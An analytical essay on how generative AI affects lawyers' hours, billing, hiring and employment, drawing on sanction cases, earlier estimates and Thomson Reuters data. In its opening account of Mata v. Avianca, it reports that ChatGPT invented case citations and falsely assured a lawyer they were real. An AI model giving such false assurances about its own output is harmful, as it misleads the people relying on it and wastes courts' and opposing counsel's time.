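The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, claiming that a serving cart had injured his knee, and Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because he had filed it too late. Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz, who had practised for 30 years, used ChatGPT to research the reply, and up to six of the cases it cited did not exist. *Why are Lawyers Afraid of AI?*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that Schwartz's attorneys later said he had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine. They also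 said a billing error had cut off his firm's full access to federal cases in Fastcase, the database it used for checking.

Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, so the judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. He and his colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the brief, then filed text from ChatGPT as if it came from the decisions. In June 2023 Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He wrote that using a reliable AI tool is not improper in itself, but he faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court questioned them. He dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late.

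The same mistake has happened at large firms and with specialist products. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, a lawyer at Ellis George used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini to prepare an outline. He sent it to K&L Gates, one of the largest American firms, whose lawyers used the material in a brief without knowing that AI had helped to write it. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The special master, a former judge appointed to handle disputes in the case, found the problem when he looked up authorities that interested him. In May 2025 he ordered the two firms to pay about $31,000. Each firm could reasonably have expected the other to check the citations, and a trial with one student per assignment can't measure that risk.

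Citing cases that AI made up can lead to sanctions, and it also takes up the time of opposing lawyers and judges, who look for the cases. The savings of the firm that used AI don't account for that time.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with false material from AI. It passed 500 decisions in late 2025 and has grown since. People representing themselves account for more of the entries than lawyers do, and little can be learned about law firms from their mistakes. The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants have prepared with AI, or how many false citations no one has noticed. The count could rise even while the tools improve, if more people use them or if courts get better at catching mistakes.

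### The 2017 sum with new rates

The trials make it possible to redo Remus and Levy's calculation with different reductions in hours, while keeping their time shares for the largest firms. The results are illustrations, not forecasts, because the invoices are more than ten years old and the 50 percent reductions in the table are assumptions, well above the largest time cut in the trial of newer tools (37 percent). "Five tasks" means legal writing, document drafting, legal research, due diligence, and legal analysis and strategy. All other tasks keep their 2017 rates.

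| Assumption | Fall in total hours (%) |
|---|---|
| 2017 rates | 13.8 |
| Legal research fully automated | 14.2 |
| Legal writing cut by 50% instead of 5% | 19.0 |
| Five tasks cut by 12% | 12.1 |
| Five tasks cut by 37% | 24.0 |
| Five tasks cut by 50% | 30.1 |
| Five tasks cut by 50%, except legal analysis at 19% | 21.3 |

Completely automating legal research would add only 0.4 percentage points, because research took up 0.5 percent of billed time. But if 5 of the 28.5 percentage points counted as legal analysis were really research, automating all the research would add about 4.5 points.

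Legal writing makes more difference, adding 5.1 points by itself. The two middle rows use the smallest and largest time cuts among the five tasks that got faster in the trial of newer tools. The smallest cut, 12 percent, gives a result below the original estimate because Remus and Levy had already assumed a 19 percent cut for legal analysis.

The result depends heavily on legal analysis, which accounts for 14.3 of the 30.1 points when all five tasks get the 50 percent cut. Leaving it at 19 percent lowers the total by almost 9 points. No trial has measured all the work that lawyers bill as legal analysis. The client memo in the GPT-4 trial comes fairly close because it asked for analysis and advice, and it had the smallest time saving of that trial's four tasks.

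Analysis is also difficult to check. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked models which side should win in 500 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They put each question to each model 20 times in the same words, using settings meant to minimize variation. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis in them. The models had weighed the arguments differently each time. These are 2024 models and deliberately close cases, but the difficulty applies to newer models as well. A lawyer who wants to rely on such an answer still has to do most of the work herself, which is weighing the arguments.

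### The 3 Geeks estimate

In 2023 McClead, Lambert and Brown, who write the legal technology blog 3 Geeks and a Law Blog, made a similar calculation for generative AI. They distrusted Goldman Sachs's figure of 44 percent and wanted one based on invoices. LexisNexis CounselLink, a billing service, gave them summary data on ten corporate clients, most of whom sent substantial work to the 50 highest-earning American law firms. They found that time entries with "draft" or "review" in the description made up 39 percent of all entries and 46.9 percent of fees. They assumed that AI could remove half of that work, or 23.5 percent of revenue.

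The method resembles Remus and Levy's but uses one broad category instead of thirteen tasks. Searching for two words is a crude way to find work AI can do, because "review" covers reading a client's email as well as a contract, and an entry for research or strategy may contain neither word. The result is also a share of fees, which matches the share of hours only if those entries cost the same per hour as the rest.

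The assumption that AI removes half the work matters more. The other number in the calculation came from the invoices, but this one was a guess, which McClead and colleagues themselves called optimistic. With Remus and Levy's 19 percent instead, the same entries would give a fall of 8.9 percent. The 12 to 37 percent range from the trial of newer tools would give a fall of 5.6 to 17.4 percent.

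## Whether saved time has meant fewer hours and fewer lawyers

Remus and Levy spread their 13 percent over five years because they expected law firms to adopt software slowly. A firm that bills by the hour loses revenue when its lawyers finish sooner, and in a partnership the cost of software comes out of the partners' profits. Many lawyers also dislike technology. Remus and Levy thought adoption would speed up if clients kept pressing firms on rates and hours. They also expected companies to speed it up by moving work to their own legal departments, which gain from efficiency because they don't bill by the hour.

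### How many lawyers use AI

Harvey's software uses language models to help lawyers do research, analyse contracts and draft documents. The company told Fortune (2025) that it had grown from 40 customers to 235 during 2024. By March 2026 it had more than 1,300, according to PYMNTS's *Harvey Raises $200 Million to Equip Law Firms With AI Agents*. In September, Harvey (2026) announced that 80 percent of the Am Law 100, the hundred American firms with the highest revenue, were using its product. These are all the company's own figures. Harvey did not say in that announcement how many hours its product had saved, and no independent study appears to have measured this.

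Its Swedish competitor Legora launched its platform in October 2024. Two years later it raised $550 million at an $8.8 billion valuation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Swedish legal AI firm Legora raises $550M led by Atreides*. Legora claims to have more than 140,000 users at over 2,400 law firms and legal departments, and more than $200 million in annual recurring revenue.

If these figures are roughly right, the largest firms bought AI tools in under three years, faster than Remus and Levy assumed. But buying a tool is weak evidence that it saves much time, because the tools are cheap compared with lawyers. Legora's revenue is about $1,400 per user per year. Harvey's is about $2,100, based on estimates of $300 million in revenue and 142,000 lawyers in *Harvey*, a profile by the investor-research site Sacra. The average lawyer at an Am Law 100 firm has a standard rate of about $1,000 an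 hour, so a licence pays for itself if it frees two or three hours a year that the firm can sell to other clients. The cost to partners is therefore no longer much of an obstacle.

Data on what lawyers do with AI are scarce. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts samples of AI conversations by task. According to Singulariki, a careers site that copies the data, gathering and analysing statutes, court decisions and legal articles made up 0.3 percent of conversations in the January 2026 release. That figure does not show how many of the users were lawyers or what share of a lawyer's day such use takes up.

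Client pressure seems to have mattered less than Remus and Levy expected. According to Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market*, more than 80 percent of senior corporate lawyers were not requiring their outside firms to use AI, and most clients did not know whether their firms used it. Remus and Levy's point about legal departments has held up better. Corporate legal departments have been ahead of law firms in using generative AI since 2022 and made up over 40 percent of Legora's new customers in the third quarter of 2026.

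### The billable hour has survived

Companies still pay for about 90 percent of their outside legal work through ordinary hourly billing, measured by dollars spent, according to Thomson Reuters. *Reports of the Billable Hour's Demise Are Greatly Exaggerated, 8am Data Finds* (Ambrogi, 2026) also describes a survey of small and midsized firms in which those billing only by the hour outnumbered those charging only flat fees by nearly five to one, and flat fees had lost ground over the past year.

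A firm that cuts its hours by a fraction *h* has to raise its rates by *h*/(1−*h*) to keep the same revenue. At the 2017 estimate of 13.8 percent, rates would have to rise 16 percent. Rates rose 7.3 percent in 2025, more than double the rate of inflation, but Thomson Reuters found that firms were not citing AI to justify the increases. Firm leaders were more worried about having to prove that their firms were still worth their existing rates.

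Firms have one way to save time without losing income, which is to use AI to cut hours they would have written off anyway. They collect only 85.6 percent of the value of associates' work, partly because they write off hours that clients would not accept. If the firm gives the associate billable work to fill the saved time, as it may, her total hours don't fall.

### Hours and jobs before and after GPT-4

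Remus and Levy's five-year period ended in 2022 without the collapse in legal work that some of their contemporaries had predicted. Billable hours at the average large or midsized firm have grown by about 0.6 percent a year since the start of the 2010s, with a strong rebound in 2021. Paralegals do much of the searching and sorting that software was supposed to take over, but the number working full-time in the United States rose from 254,000 in 2000 to 388,000 in 2022, according to official survey data in FRED's *Employed full time* table.

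| Year | Lawyers' jobs | Full-time paralegals |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 833,100 | 361,000 |
| 2022 | 826,300 | 388,000 |
| 2023 | – | 371,000 |
| 2024 | 864,800 | 380,000 |
| 2025 | – | 378,000 |

The lawyer figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, as reported by the careers sites Truity and CareerExplorer for the first two years. They cover lawyers in government and companies as well as law firms. The number of jobs fell slightly in the year before GPT-4 and rose 4.7 percent over the next two years.

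The paralegal figures are noisier, and the Bureau's two surveys disagree. Its household survey shows a small fall in full-time paralegals between 2024 and 2025. Its employer survey shows a 7 percent rise, from 367,220 in May 2024 (*Paralegals and Legal Assistants salary*) to 392,880 a year later (WageDex's *Paralegals and Legal Assistants Salary*). Neither shows a collapse, and a change of a few thousand in one year means little.

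Law firms' hours have grown faster since GPT-4 than they did in the 2010s. Thomson Reuters, which also sells AI tools to lawyers, collects financial data from 184 American firms. Total billable hours at the average firm rose 1.9 percent in 2025, the third-best year since the financial crisis. (Its report gives another figure of 2.5 percent, apparently adjusted for differences in working days.) Firms increased their number of lawyers by 2.9 percent, so hours per lawyer fell about 1 percent.

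The growth continued in the first quarter of 2026, when hours rose by 2.7 percent and rates by 7.0 percent, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). The index also shows a 0.4 percent fall in "productivity", but this means billable hours per lawyer, so a lawyer who did the same work in less time would count as less productive. Thomson Reuters had forecast that hours would be shrinking by the middle of the year, but its *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026) put 2026 on course to be the strongest year for hours since 2021.

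Growth in hours differed by firm size, which matters for the 2017 estimate because Remus and Levy based it on firms with more than 1,000 lawyers. Hours barely grew at Am Law 100 firms in 2025, while they rose nearly 5 percent at midsized firms in the second half of the year. Clients were moving work to firms that often charged 40 percent less, which is enough to explain the difference without AI. Automation could also have produced it if the largest firms adopted it first.

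### Fewer graduates at the largest firms

The clearest sign of weakness is in entry-level hiring. Mehta, in *Legal Hiring Is Up. Just Not for Everyone*, reports National Association for Law Placement data showing that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired fewer graduates from the class of 2025. But American legal services as a whole had 21,700 more jobs in July 2026 than a year earlier, a rise of 1.8 percent.

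AI may have contributed to the fall in graduate hiring, but the timing makes other causes at least as likely. Large American firms usually choose their new associates about two years ahead, through summer programmes, so they made many of these decisions in 2023. Firms had hired aggressively in 2021 and 2022, and demand had since softened. Some clients also refused to pay for beginners long before language models. In 2011, a fifth of corporate legal departments refused to let first- or second-year lawyers work on their cases.

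Junior lawyers also tend to be affected first when firms need fewer people, whatever the reason. In the layoffs of 2009, before predictive coding was widely used, the largest firms cut 8.7 percent of their associates, about twice the rate for all their lawyers. A firm that expects AI to reduce its hours may hire fewer junior lawyers because that is easier than dismissing partners, even if the software saves partners just as much time.

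A fall in graduate hiring therefore doesn't contradict Remus and Levy's finding that how hard a task is for people is only loosely related to how hard it is for machines. They compared how much of each group's work software could do, and hiring also depends on other things. They also estimated that the newest associates would lose the most hours, because of document review.

Applying the larger savings from the recent trials to the 2017 invoices narrows the gap between junior and senior lawyers, because language models help with reading and writing, which lawyers do at every level. If AI cuts the time spent on writing, drafting, research, due diligence and analysis by 37 percent, and the other tasks keep their 2017 rates, hours fall by 25.6 percent for the newest associates, 24.5 percent for other associates and 22.1 percent for partners. The newest associates' fall is about 15 percent larger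 than the partners', compared with more than a third larger at the original rates.

In the second quarter of 2026, associates and non-equity partners (who have the title but don't own a share of the firm) worked more hours than a year earlier, while equity partners worked fewer. This also doesn't fit a simple story of juniors being replaced. Thomson Reuters interprets it as firms deliberately choosing to have fewer owners and more people working below them, because that is more profitable.

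### How hours can rise while lawyers work faster

If the volume of legal work grows by *w* and output per hour by *g*, hours change by (1+*w*)/(1+*g*) − 1. With output per hour growing 2.5 percent a year, hours rise whenever the volume of work grows faster than that.

The 1.9 percent rise in hours in 2025 is therefore compatible with very different effects of AI. The volume of legal work grew by 1.9 percent if productivity didn't change, but by 4.4 percent if productivity grew by 2.5 percent. Determining which occurred requires a measure of legal output that doesn't depend on hours, and Remus and Levy noted that white-collar occupations generally lack one. Counting contracts or briefs wouldn't be enough, because some are far more complicated than others.

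The figures make very large savings hard to believe. The largest time savings in the trials imply a 24 percent cut in the hours needed for the same work. If firms had achieved that cut evenly over 2023 to 2025, output per hour would have grown by 9.6 percent a year, and the volume of work would have had to grow by almost 12 percent in 2025 to produce the recorded rise in hours. Tariffs, trade disputes and changes in federal regulation brought firms a lot of business that year, but many companies' legal budgets were flat, and they are unlikely to have bought that much more legal work.

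### Where more legal work could come from

Remus and Levy assumed a constant volume of legal work to keep the calculation simple, but they gave several reasons why cheaper legal work might lead to more of it. One is that many people with legal problems never hire a lawyer. DoNotPay, a simple automated adviser, had helped British drivers overturn at least 160,000 parking tickets by 2016, and not all of those drivers would otherwise have paid for legal help. LegalZoom, which sells document templates online, told Remus and Levy that most of its customers would not have gone to a lawyer, though it had an obvious interest in seeming harmless to the profession. But in both cases, people got more legal help without adding to lawyers' hours. Unmet need creates work for lawyers only if some of the new customers also need a lawyer, for instance because an automated service shows them that their problem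 is more serious than they thought.

Lawsuits are different because how much work each side does depends partly on the other. If AI saves each side 20 hours of reading, one may use the time to look for another argument, which the other then has to answer. Both could end up working as long as before without either gaining an advantage. Remus and Levy called this a possible arms race. The amount at stake limits it, since a client has little reason to spend $300,000 on a dispute over $100,000.

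Discovery provides some evidence that this can happen. People working in the field told Remus and Levy that predictive coding had replaced contract lawyers in parts of document review, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep employment steady. This evidence comes from interviews rather than employment data, and the volume grew at least partly because digital records spread, not because lawyers chose to do more.

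Recent data on hours don't settle the question. Litigation hours at the firms in Thomson Reuters' data grew by 2.5 percent in 2025, as we would expect from an arms race, but hours on mergers and acquisitions grew faster, by 3.3 percent. Lawyers in a deal also bargain against each other, so some of that growth could have a similar cause, though the economic upheaval of 2025 is a simpler explanation for both increases. AI also creates legal work. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) lists AI-related work, along with higher rates, among the reasons for large firms' growth.

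Remus and Levy expected hours to fall in work that takes a fixed amount of effort and has no opponent, such as writing a will, setting up a company or checking compliance with a particular law. If a lawyer can write a will in half the time, she has to write twice as many to stay equally busy. A lower price may attract people who had put off getting a will, but someone who already has one rarely needs another. Solo practitioners do much of this work, and neither the 2017 invoices nor Thomson Reuters' data cover them. Large firms could be getting busier while lawyers who mostly write wills lose work.

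Legal work can also move from law firms to their clients' own lawyers. In a 2024 survey by Thomson Reuters, 52 percent of corporate legal staff expected a larger share of legal work to move in-house over the next five years. If a company's lawyers use AI to take over routine contracts from a law firm, the firm's hours fall by more than AI has saved, because the company's lawyers now work some of those hours.

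### From tasks to jobs

Paralegals are a good test of Levy's warning that automating one part of a job rarely eliminates the rest. Singulariki reports that in 2013 Frey and Osborne estimated a roughly 90 percent probability that paralegals' work could be automated. They gave no date, but twelve years later the United States still had 378,000 full-time paralegals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects little or no change in their number between 2024 and 2034, compared with 4 percent growth for lawyers. Levy's warning has held up so far, although a job can survive while employers need fewer people to do it.

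Remus and Levy's method may overstate the total savings because it treats tasks as separate. Multiplying each task's time share by its hours reduction assumes that saving an hour on research leaves the time needed for everything else unchanged. But a lawyer who reads twenty cases to find the right three also learns which arguments judges have rejected. If software finds the three cases, she may have to do some of that reading later, when she plans her strategy or prepares for a hearing. If this kind of extra work used up a fifth of the time saved on document review and the moderate tasks, the 2017 estimate would fall from 13.8 to 11.6 percent.

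The quality of one task can also affect the value of improving another. In the O-ring model, which the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, a product's value depends on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a brief's research and argument each have a quality of 0.9 out of 1, so the brief's value is 0.81. Raising the argument's quality by 0.05 adds 0.045 to that value. If software first makes the research perfect, the same improvement adds 0.05. The lawyer now has more reason to work on the argument, so she may use the saved hours to improve the brief instead of finishing early. Her hours then fall by less than estimated, even though the software saves as much research time as expected.

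Both effects make the 2017 estimate too high, but the links between tasks can also make it too low. The 19 percent rate for moderate tasks leaves out what the bank in Remus and Levy's example saved by regrouping its employees' tasks. If law firms reorganised as thoroughly and saved the bank's full 28 percent on moderate tasks, the estimate would rise to 17.4 percent. But the bank gained directly from needing fewer people for the same volume of checks, whereas a firm that bills by the hour gains only if it can find other work for its lawyers or charge more for what they do.
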